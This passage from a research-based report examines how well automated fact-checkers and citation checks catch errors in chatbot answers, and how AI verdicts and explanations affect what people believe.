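*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) later tested automated fact-checkers on 786 claims. SAFE agreed with a majority of human raters 84% of the time and FActScore 70%. BAFE, a simpler method that searches only once per claim, reached 89%. The paper attributes FActScore's low agreement rate mainly to the limited information it can draw on.

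### False claims that current systems pass

A system's rate of agreement with human raters doesn't distinguish between passing false claims and rejecting true ones. Zheng and colleagues report the first kind of mistake separately. The table gives the share of unsupported claims that each system passed as supported on FaStFact-Bench, a set of chatbot answers whose claims people have labelled.

| System | How it looks for evidence | Unsupported claims passed |
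|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Up to five searches per claim | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | No search | 61% |
| VeriScore | Searches only for claims it considers checkable | 50% |
| FIRE | Searches until it can decide | 48% |
| FActScore | Looks up passages for each claim | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No search | 42% |
| VeriFastScore | Searches by sentence, then extracts and checks claims together | 36% |
| EAVer | Groups related claims and searches when unsure | 36% |

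Even the best systems passed more than a third of the unsupported claims. At that rate, checking would cut an error rate of 10% to about 4% at best. Searching did not always help. SAFE, which ran on GPT-4.1 in this test, passed slightly more unsupported claims than GPT-4.1 did without searching. Newer models may do better.

These rates also leave out errors that a system never extracted as claims. A claim counted as judged only if it matched one on the human list, and the older systems often split answers into claims very differently from the people who made that list.

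When EAVer is confident about a whole group of related claims, it judges them without searching. On another set of answers, its verdicts were right for only 85% of the claims it was highly confident about. A user who sees "supported" can't tell whether EAVer looked the claim up or a model rated it as true without a search.

Research reports are harder to check than biographies because the evidence for one claim may be spread across several papers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on 621 claims from such reports. The last two columns below are calculated from their results. The final column uses the formula from the first section and assumes that 27% of claims are unsupported before checking, which was the unsupported share among claims without a planted error.

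| Checker | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims passed | Unsupported among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 41% | 20% | 15% |
| GPT-Researcher | 99% | 78% | 23% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 92% | 20% | 8% |

SAFE passed far fewer unsupported claims here than on FaStFact-Bench, but it also rejected most of the supported ones. Huang and colleagues explain that systems like SAFE read only short search extracts and often label a claim "unsupported" when they find nothing. GPT-Researcher makes the opposite mistake and accepts pages as evidence when they are merely about the right topic. Huang and colleagues' own system, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about details.

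The comparison probably makes DeepFact-Eval look better than it is, because experts had revised the benchmark's labels after reading the verdicts and reasons of several AI systems, including two versions of DeepFact-Eval. The paper acknowledges that revising labels this way can tune a benchmark to the systems involved.

The lowest rate of false passes comes from a much narrower task, checking financial claims against companies' filed data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes VeriFin, which does this and uses a logic solver for the arithmetic. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. This suggests a false-pass rate below about 0.5% for claims like these, but few claims in ordinary prose have a filed number to compare with.

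All such rates depend on labels that may be wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) re-examined 1,749 items from fact-checking benchmarks and found 6.7% mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous. After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items, the best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 86 out of 100, up from 76.

Two checkers can also give very different results on the same text. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined answers from Reddit's AI search. One checker marked 28.8% of 2,000 claims as unsupported and another marked 11.0%, while both marked only 8.7%. A company could therefore report a much lower error rate by choosing the second checker.

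### What "supported" establishes

The 2018 dataset FEVER introduced the labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough info", which have since become standard, according to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026). Many systems merge the last two into "unsupported". The labels describe how a claim compares with a source, not whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues define support relative to a particular source that the user trusts, and assume that the source doesn't contradict itself.

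Even Wikipedia doesn't always meet that condition. On film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala's page, a table correctly listed one award for a film, while the text said the film had won him various awards. A checker that retrieved only the text would accept the error.

A source that was correct when written can also become outdated. Last year's tax guide, for example, supports a threshold that may have changed since. Huang and colleagues distinguish scientific claims "supported by a text" from those "supported by scientific consensus", because the text may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

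Several agreeing pages may all rely on a single source. If ten websites copied one news agency's report, they all repeat any mistake in it, and a checker that counts them as ten confirmations will greatly overestimate the support for the claim. A language model may also have written a page that the search finds. If that model made the same error as the chatbot, the page will seem to confirm it.

Failing to find support is ambiguous too. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's claims that the freelancers had marked as unsupported. In seven cases, Wikipedia didn't directly contradict the claim but would probably have mentioned it if it were true. For example, the pages on the actress Julia Faye and the film *Cleopatra* didn't mention each other. This is reasonable evidence against a major role, but it would be weak evidence against a minor one.

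Three more of the 30 were the freelancers' own mistakes, typically because they had not found the information on the person's page. One claim was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. This wasn't on his page, but it was on the newspaper's.

A checker should report a failed search for evidence differently from evidence that contradicts the claim. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs the model to do this. The model must also give separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the evidence as a whole does, and it may answer "partial" when a source supports only part of the claim.

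The choice of source affects negative verdicts more than positive ones. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE's procedure. The modified procedure's counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but its counts of unsupported claims correlated at only 0.82.

Obscure subjects are difficult for both the chatbot and the checker because little has been written about them. Perplexity's score on biographies fell by about half as the people became more obscure, even though it could search the web. Recent events are similarly difficult until someone publishes a reliable account.

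Few professional fact-checks confirm that a claim is true. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 118,112 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed in English and found that only 8.0% had been rated true or mostly true. Fact-checkers mostly choose claims that are spreading widely or look suspicious, so someone who wants to confirm an ordinary fact from a chatbot will seldom find a fact-check of it.

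### A dangerous answer that scores 95%

Suppose someone has picked some mushrooms and a chatbot describes the death cap like this:

> The death cap (*Amanita phalloides*) is a mushroom native to Europe that has spread to North America and Australia. It often grows near oaks. It has a greenish cap, white gills, a ring on the stem and a cup-like sac at the base. It contains amatoxins, which damage the liver and can damage the kidneys. Symptoms usually begin at least six hours after the meal and include vomiting and diarrhoea. The patient may then seem to recover. Some patients need a liver transplant, and some die. Cooking the mushroom destroys the poison.

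The text contains 20 atomic claims: four about the mushroom's name and origin (counting "is a mushroom" as one), one about its spread to Australia, one about oaks, four about its appearance, three about its poison, six about symptoms and outcomes, and one about cooking. All are true except the last, the claim about cooking. Amatoxins survive cooking, so a person who believes that claim could die.

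The score is 19 ÷ 20, or 95%. The text would get the same score if the only error were about Australia, because FActScore gives every claim equal weight. Giving the cooking claim 20 times the weight of each other claim would lower the score to 19 ÷ 39, or 49%. But whoever set the weights would have to know which claim mattered most, and could then check that claim first.

Even the 95% score depends on a perfect checker. A checker that passes 36% of false claims has a 36% chance of missing the error about cooking. If it missed that error and passed all the true claims, the text would score 100%. A checker that rejects 8% of true claims would flag one or two of the 19 true claims on average, so a score near 95% would look normal even for a text with no errors. The user therefore needs to see which claims failed.

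### True claims that mislead

*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) calls content misleading if it is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. Checking that each claim follows from true premises does not rule this out, because readers also draw conclusions that do not strictly follow from the text.

A claim can mislead by leaving something out. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example "Electronic gadgets mandatory for e-census in 2023", which omits that the government would provide the gadgets, so readers may think they have to buy one. Professional fact-checkers often deal with claims like this. Of 214,646 claims in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 19.4% had verdicts such as "half true" or "missing context", which a choice between "supported" and "unsupported"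 cannot express.

Chatbots can leave out important facts without intent to deceive. In an example from Min and colleagues, a biography of Mary I of England explained how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. The biography scored well because FActScore checks only the claims a text contains. A chatbot that gave fewer facts, or declined questions about people who are hard to describe accurately, could score higher still.

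Software can look for a missing fact if someone specifies which fact matters. For summaries, *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) proposes changing that fact in the original document and measuring how much the summary depends on it. If the summary hardly depends on the fact, it probably omits it. The method worked on four open-weight models, though its results varied with the wording of the document. A user who asks an open question has no original document to change and may not know what is missing.

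Software that splits sentences into separate claims can easily miss a false causal link. "Sales fell because the company changed its logo" contains two facts that a search can confirm, that sales fell and that the logo changed. Neither shows that the logo change caused the drop. A good split would keep the causal claim as a third item, but a writer can imply the same thing without "because" by putting one sentence after the other.

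Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether checkers detect this. They had GPT-4o mini split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events within each summary, and had the model write a new story in that order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, and she leaves him and later goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

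People who inspected 200 of the altered stories found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the overall meaning. The researchers then measured how well checkers could tell accurate summaries from altered ones when given the source. FActScore had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. GPT-4o mini, the best of the tested models that read the whole text, reached only 0.64. It did worst when the order had changed only slightly.

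The researchers' method, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as the individual claims. It beat the other claim-by-claim methods by over 8%, but it could still make many mistakes. The models in the test are now old, and a current one may notice more when it reads the whole text. But a newer model would not fix FActScore's main problem, which is that it judges each claim without considering the order.

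*SoK* describes the evidence on whether splitting helps as mixed, because it can improve accuracy but also introduces mistakes. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which checks comments in reviews of scientific papers, found that splitting comments into premises was about as accurate as having GPT-5.5 judge each comment whole, and cost about half as much. For prose in general, it seems sensible to have a model read the whole text as well, since checking the parts separately cannot reveal that their order is misleading.

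### How they compare with human fact-checkers

The strongest argument for automated checking is its low cost. Checking a biography by hand cost Min and colleagues $4. Checking one with SAFE cost about $0.49 in the 2025 comparison, though it took almost 29 minutes. BAFE was over seven times cheaper and four times faster than SAFE. EAVer needed about three searches per answer, compared with 107 for SAFE.

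Specialist claims are more expensive to check, whether people or AI systems do the checking. Huang and colleagues needed over 400 hours of expert work to build a benchmark of 944 claims, an average of about 25 minutes per claim. DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, so checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350. Checking ten related claims at a time would reduce that to about $63, but it lowered accuracy on the benchmark from 83% to 76%.

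Automated fact-checking is cheap enough to cover every claim, which can matter more than accuracy on any single one. In the earlier example of a 40-claim report with two errors, a person who checked five random claims perfectly had a 24% chance of finding at least one error. Software that checked all 40 and passed 36% of false claims would have an 87% chance, if its mistakes were independent. It would also flag some true claims, which a person would have to spend time sorting out.

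Human checkers are an imperfect standard too. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Most of these claims contained planted errors, so many of the specialists' mistakes were probably failures to spot one. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing AI systems' verdicts and evidence. In this experiment, people were much better at judging verdicts and evidence they were given than at checking claims from scratch.

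The evidence that software is more consistent than people is weaker. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), five people labelled 30 chatbot answers about history, and agreement among them was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement between the majority of model judges and the human majority was 0.72. But taking a majority removes some individual mistakes, so the second figure would tend to be higher even if each model were no more reliable than each person. Min and colleagues' freelancers, who had the easier task of comparing biographies with Wikipedia, agreed on 88% to 96% of claims.

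Models also differ from professionals in which errors they make. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's judgements with verdicts from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The model correctly identified 91% of the false or mostly false claims but only 66% of the true or mostly true ones. It was much more prone to label claims false than the systems tested on chatbot answers. The researchers set its threshold on these same claims, about nine in ten of which were false, so it may behave quite differently on chatbot answers, where most claims are true.

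*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", or say they lacked information. Without search, the standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each rating equal weight. Models designed for step-by-step reasoning were not much better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the Gemini models' scores, probably because those models rarely found useful sources.

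When DeVerna and colleagues also supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score was 0.90. They conclude that models can judge claims well if they have the right information. That is a generous reading, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict and the right summary was almost always among those supplied, so a model could get a high score by copying the verdict.

GPT-4o with web search had a similar shortcut, since 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim. Much of its success probably came from finding articles that human fact-checkers had already written, which don't exist for most of the claims in a chatbot's answer.

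## Checking citations

A citation lets ordinary users check an answer themselves by opening the source and reading it. They can first check that the source exists, which software can do very easily. Then they can read it to see whether it says what the answer says. Finally, they can judge whether the source is right, which takes other evidence or knowledge of the subject.

### A real paper and a wrong conclusion

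Suppose someone asks about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, and a chatbot replies:

> According to a 2026 study, about 11% of the claims in Google's AI Overviews are false.

The link works and leads to a real conference paper, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). A user who searches the paper for "11" will find that number in the abstract. But the 11.0% there is the share of claims that the cited pages did not support, and an unsupported claim can be true.

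In the paper's breakdown of this figure, the cited pages didn't address 7.0% of the 98,020 claims. For example, one overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, which may well be true, but none of its sources mentioned that ticket seller. For another 1.4%, the sources conflicted. Only 2.7% of the claims contradicted a source. One of these said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the source described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Even when a claim contradicts a source, the source could be wrong.

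The user can correct "false" to "unsupported" by reading the abstract, but deciding whether 11% is a good estimate takes longer. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview backed it, even loosely, so a stricter standard would give a higher figure. For example, they accepted a claim that the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m., although the page that gave that time was about the 2025 ceremony.

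### Sources that do not exist

In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results.

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* found that AI search tools got more than 60% of 1,600 queries wrong. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but showed doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies. The researchers ran each query only once, and the tools they tested are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

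In Grok 3's 200 replies, 154 citations led to error pages. Sometimes Grok identified the right article but invented its URL, so a user who finds a dead link should search for the title before concluding that the source is fake. A working link doesn't guarantee that the citation is correct either, since DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts.

Courts have seen many invented sources. Damien Charlotin, who teaches AI and law at HEC Paris, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*, which collects legal decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in court filings. With some exceptions, it includes only cases where the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, usually a fake citation.

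The database listed 129 cases in about May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,545 on 4 June 2026, according to the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. It therefore grew by about five cases a day between June and October, though some of that growth may come from courts and Charlotin getting better at finding cases.

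Lawyers have the training and databases to look up a case in minutes, and they know that a judge or an opponent may do the same. The court cases involving invented citations show that some lawyers still don't check. We can't tell from the total how common this is among lawyers, because it includes people who represented themselves and leaves out invented citations that no court noticed. Nobody can calculate a rate without also knowing how many filings used AI.

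Confirming that each case exists would not catch all of these errors. Burton, in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, describes filings that contain false quotations or cite a real case for a principle it does not support. Legal research tools that search real case law also produce hallucinations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found rates of 17% to 33%.

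UNC Law Library also reports that one state's court rules now require filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A filing could meet that standard and still rely on a decision that a higher court has since overturned.

### Sources that say something else

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest international tests of AI answers about news. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions. They asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, then rated 2,709 replies.

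In the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45% of AI replies had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of replies. This category covers missing sources, false statements about sources, and claims that the cited page does not support. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its replies, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each.

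One error concerned Peter Sullivan, a British man who spent more than 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT wrote that the police reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The link and the investigation were real, but the wrong order of events made the police look slower to act than they were.

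Some citations gave an impression of research without supporting the claims. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called these "ceremonial citations". Perplexity attached 19 links to an answer about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake but referred to only three of them in the text.

The BBC's results suggest some improvement since a similar test it ran six months earlier. The share of its replies with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. Copilot's rate of sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%. The comparison is rough because the tests covered only 362 and 237 replies, and the BBC used some paid or business versions in the first test but only free ones in the second. Sourcing was still a weakness in Full Fact's 2026 test. TRT Haber reports that Chris Morris said the answers were often incomplete, lacking in context or poorly sourced.

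A more recent audit found much weaker support than Xu and colleagues did. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and used a model, HallOumi, to compare statements in the overviews with the pages they cited. After correcting for HallOumi's mistakes, they estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements the model could check, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

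The difference between the two rates of unsupported statements, 11% and roughly 43%, probably has several causes. Xu and colleagues used popular searches, half of them about sport, while the health questions were longer and harder. The two teams also used different models as checkers. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page in the overview, whereas Agnoli and colleagues appear to have accepted only the pages attached to the statement. This stricter test is closer to a user clicking the link beside a sentence.

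These rates affect how much a spot check reveals. If 43% of the cited statements in an answer lack support, a user who checks three at random has about an 82% chance of finding at least one unsupported statement. If the rate is 11%, the chance is about 30%, so finding three good citations is only weak evidence that the rest are good.

Checking the citations also misses statements that have none. In the health audit, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a citation. Google cited nothing in 17.6% of the overviews for the riskiest questions, compared with 6.4% for the least risky.

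Deep-research tools write long reports from many sources, which gives users far more citations to check. Huang and colleagues found that 27% of claims in such reports were unsupported, not counting planted errors. This figure is not directly comparable with those above, because their checkers could look for evidence beyond the source attached to a claim.

### Supported but still wrong

A source can support an answer and still be out of date. According to TRT Haber, Gemini and Claude sometimes gave Full Fact's testers a figure of £8.86 a week for the payment asylum seekers receive. That rate had changed to £9.95 in June 2025. An official page from before the change would support the old figure, so a user who opened it would have to check the date to notice the error.

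Sources can also be unsuitable. In the EBU and BBC study, Perplexity took a claim from a satirical column and presented it to Radio France as fact: that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could provoke hostility. When the startup Forum AI studied chatbots' answers about news, the chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of replies about foreign policy, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI also found that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors. It graded the answers with its own AI model, so this finding needs independent confirmation.

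Agnoli and colleagues tested whether better-supported answers are more accurate by having GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The share of supported statements had almost no relationship with the score for accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4% of the available points, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations. The researchers suggest this may be because the model writes its answer first and then finds pages to go with it.

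This result suggests that users shouldn't trust a health answer more just because its citations check out. Physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful statements to avoid for 2,065 of the questions, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained at least one. But the study doesn't show that an unsupported statement is as likely to be true as a supported one, because it compared scores for whole answers, and most of the points lost for accuracy were for missing content, not false statements. Mistakes by the two automatic graders could also hide a real relationship.

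### How often people open the sources

Most evidence on whether people check citations comes from surveys, which rely on people reporting their own habits accurately. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026 has a lower figure. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 4% of respondents always or often click from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, though, and only about 10% of people use chatbots for news each week. If all the frequent clickers were weekly users, they would make up about 40% of that group.

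Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased searches that ended without any click by 33%. This shows that people visit fewer websites when they get a summary, but not how often they open the summary's own sources. Agnoli and colleagues cite work by the Pew Research Center that suggests people rarely open those sources.

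Even people who check sources for a living can struggle to check a chatbot's answers. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for half an hour on tasks from their own work. The participants thought aloud and did not know the study was about checking. Nine said they did not trust language models, yet six noticed errors and accepted them without checking further.

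Several participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that this moment may never come. Checks that seemed to succeed also made people less careful. One participant looked up a quotation, found its two halves in separate sentences of the paper, decided it was correct and did not check the next two quotations.

Many replies looked relevant because they restated the question and then listed papers with fitting titles. Three participants checked and found that some of these papers did not support the claims. One said that the title had seemed relevant and that they saw the problem only after reading the paper.

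Other checks failed for practical reasons. Some participants searched a paper for the chatbot's wording and found nothing because the chatbot had rephrased the point. One participant asked for sources three times and received invented references in a convincing academic format. Another discarded a paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

Sixteen volunteers are too few to show how common any of these problems are, and most of the volunteers used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The method also misses cases where people decided not to check something and didn't say so. But the volunteers were experienced readers of research, so the public probably has at least as much trouble.

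### What software can settle

Several tools make citations easier to check, but none of them can tell a user whether the source is right.

| Tool | Does the source exist? | Does it say this? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic existence check | Yes, if it compares the details | No |
| Exact quotation that software matches to the source | Yes | Partly |
| Link to highlighted text | Yes | Yes, if someone reads the passage and its context |
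| Model that compares the claim with the source | Only if it fetches the source itself | Yes, with some errors |

An existence check looks up each reference in a catalogue or follows its link. Charlotin offers a tool called Pelaikan that does this for legal filings. A good check also compares the title, author and date, because a link can lead to the wrong page. Existence checks can wrongly flag real references when a catalogue is incomplete or a page has moved. For the claim about AI Overviews, an existence check would confirm that the paper is real but miss the change from "unsupported" to "false".

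Asking the chatbot for the exact passage makes it easier to see what the source says. The user can then search the page for the quotation, and software can do the same for hundreds of quotations. Chatbots invent quotations too, so this check is worth doing. In the EBU and BBC study, 12% of the 1,053 replies with direct quotations had significant problems with the accuracy of those quotations. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave two quotations that appeared to be made up and reworded a third.

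A genuine quotation can still mislead. Xu and colleagues' paper contains the words "generally don't hallucinate", but they come from Google's description of its own product, which Xu and colleagues set out to test. If a chatbot quoted those words as the paper's conclusion, the quotation would still pass an exact-match check.

Links that highlight the cited passage make citations easier to check because they show the passage in context. Some of Google's citations already include the relevant words in the link, so a browser can jump to them. If the abstract's sentence were highlighted, a reader would see "unsupported" within seconds. Highlighting would also have helped the researchers who searched for the chatbot's wording and found nothing. It doesn't help people who never click, and those who do still have to read the surrounding text for limits or exceptions.

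Models can compare claims with sources in bulk, but their judgments need checking too. One such model, HallOumi, agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, it rejected a statement that the coders considered supported. A user could use a model like this to choose which citations to read first, instead of accepting its rejections as final.

To find out whether the source is right, the user has to check elsewhere. A user could answer the question about asylum payments in a minute by checking the government's current list of rates. The parent whose child has bumped their head should call a doctor or a medical helpline, even if every link in the overview works.

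## What users do with a verdict and how to report one

A checker can return the right verdict and still leave the user believing something false. Suppose a table-tennis club with 12 teams of four players asks a chatbot to plan a league. It replies:

> The league needs at least 11 rounds, and the script below writes a schedule with exactly 11. The sports hall holds 200 people. About 160 spectators will come to the final round, so the hall is big enough.

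The club secretary gets Lean to accept a proof of the first claim, tests the script, and finds the hall's capacity on the council's website. Everything passes, and she tells the committee that the plan is verified. But all 48 players will also be in the hall for the final round, and 48 + 160 = 208, which is over the limit. The checks were all correct, but nobody had checked the forecast or the conclusion that the hall is big enough. The committee took "verified" to cover both.

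People make a similar mistake with news. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that putting warnings on some false headlines makes the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. They explain that readers treat a false story with no warning as if someone had validated it. The two experiments had 6,739 participants in the US, and adding "Verified" tags to true stories removed the problem, according to MIT News. A fact-checker that flags two claims in a chatbot's answer and leaves the rest unmarked could well have the same effect, so it should mark the claims it skipped as "not checked".

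People also use labels to judge things the labels don't describe. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, participants used the presence or absence of a label to judge whether a post's claim was true. The label shows only whether the image is AI-generated, and a genuine photograph can accompany a false claim. Participants were more likely to believe misleading posts with unlabelled, human-made images.

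### Explanations that convince people of errors

Many checkers give reasons along with a verdict. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, from 2023, tested how such reasons affect people. Each of its 80 participants judged 20 claims, half of them false, which other people had written to be hard to judge. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw passages from Wikipedia, an explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict, ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, or the passages and the explanation together. The table shows the share of claims that people judged correctly when ChatGPT's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

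| Shown with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People with a wrong explanation did worse than people with no help. Some wrote that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. Adding the passages to the explanation did not clearly help, although people who had both spent as long on each claim as people who had only the passages.

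People were about as accurate with the explanation (74% correct) as with the passages (73%), and less accurate with the claims alone (59%). Those given the explanation took one minute per claim, while those given the passages took two and a half. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so someone who agreed with every verdict would have done slightly better than the average person in either group.

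The model was GPT-3.5, and current models are right more often. If the rates in the table stayed the same, people would judge more claims correctly with explanations than with passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. But they would still catch fewer of its errors with explanations. Explanations therefore make sense for a user who has many low-stakes claims to judge, while passages are better for a user with one claim where a mistake would be serious.

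Better models' errors may also be harder to catch if those models contradict themselves less often. The most common reason people overruled a wrong explanation (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

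### Wrong and uncertain verdicts

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested ChatGPT's verdicts on 40 political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain verdicts on the other two. It labelled three of the true headlines true and four false, and gave uncertain verdicts on the other 13.

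About half of the 2,159 participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Seeing ChatGPT's verdicts did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had labelled false fell by 12.75 percentage points. Belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points, as if people took "unsure" as a partial endorsement. This result is less secure because there were only two such headlines.

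Fact-checks written by people improved discernment by 18 points. These fact-checks gave a clear verdict on every headline, while ChatGPT's answers were often uncertain, and DeVerna and colleagues collected the data on them a year later. The result therefore does not show that readers trust people more than software.

Some participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdict. Those who looked were more likely to believe false headlines than those who didn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly labeled them false. The verdict may not have caused this, because people may have looked mainly at verdicts on stories they already believed and then ignored them.

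### Evidence works better than argument

A more recent experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave people the source itself. The 162 participants checked facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one article reported that a feeding scheme in Scotland had cut attacks on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The planted wrong answer was that the scheme had raised breeding success by 35%.

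One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation. Their overall accuracy was 86%, 83% and 81%, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the groups differed greatly in the kind of mistake they made. The last three columns below are calculated from the paper's averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

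| Shown with the answer | Time per correct judgement | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 26% | 9% | 11% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 60% | 2% | 21% |

People who saw an explanation accepted 60% of the wrong answers, so their approval was a weak check. Those who saw the three paragraphs caught the most errors but also rejected more right answers, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes left out information they needed.

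Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. For simple answers, such as where a study took place, all three groups were about equally accurate. For answers that listed or summarised several points, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. People with three paragraphs were in between, though not clearly less accurate than those with the whole article. Irons and colleagues had not planned this analysis and call it preliminary. The result makes sense, though, because a few paragraphs can confirm one part of a summary without showing what is missing from the rest.

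The experiment tested explanations under less favorable conditions than its description suggests. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was correct or not. But they had prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although its output sometimes disputed the answer anyway. A model with neutral instructions would probably mislead people less. Many users, however, give a similar prompt when they ask a chatbot to explain why its answer is right.

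Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested an automated fact-checker trained for the job on sentences written by Gemini. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people judged 69.3% correctly without help and 73.3% when they saw the search results and quotations it had found. This evidence helped when the fact-checker's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. When people also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did even better on the sentences it got right, but significantly worse than unaided people on those it got wrong.

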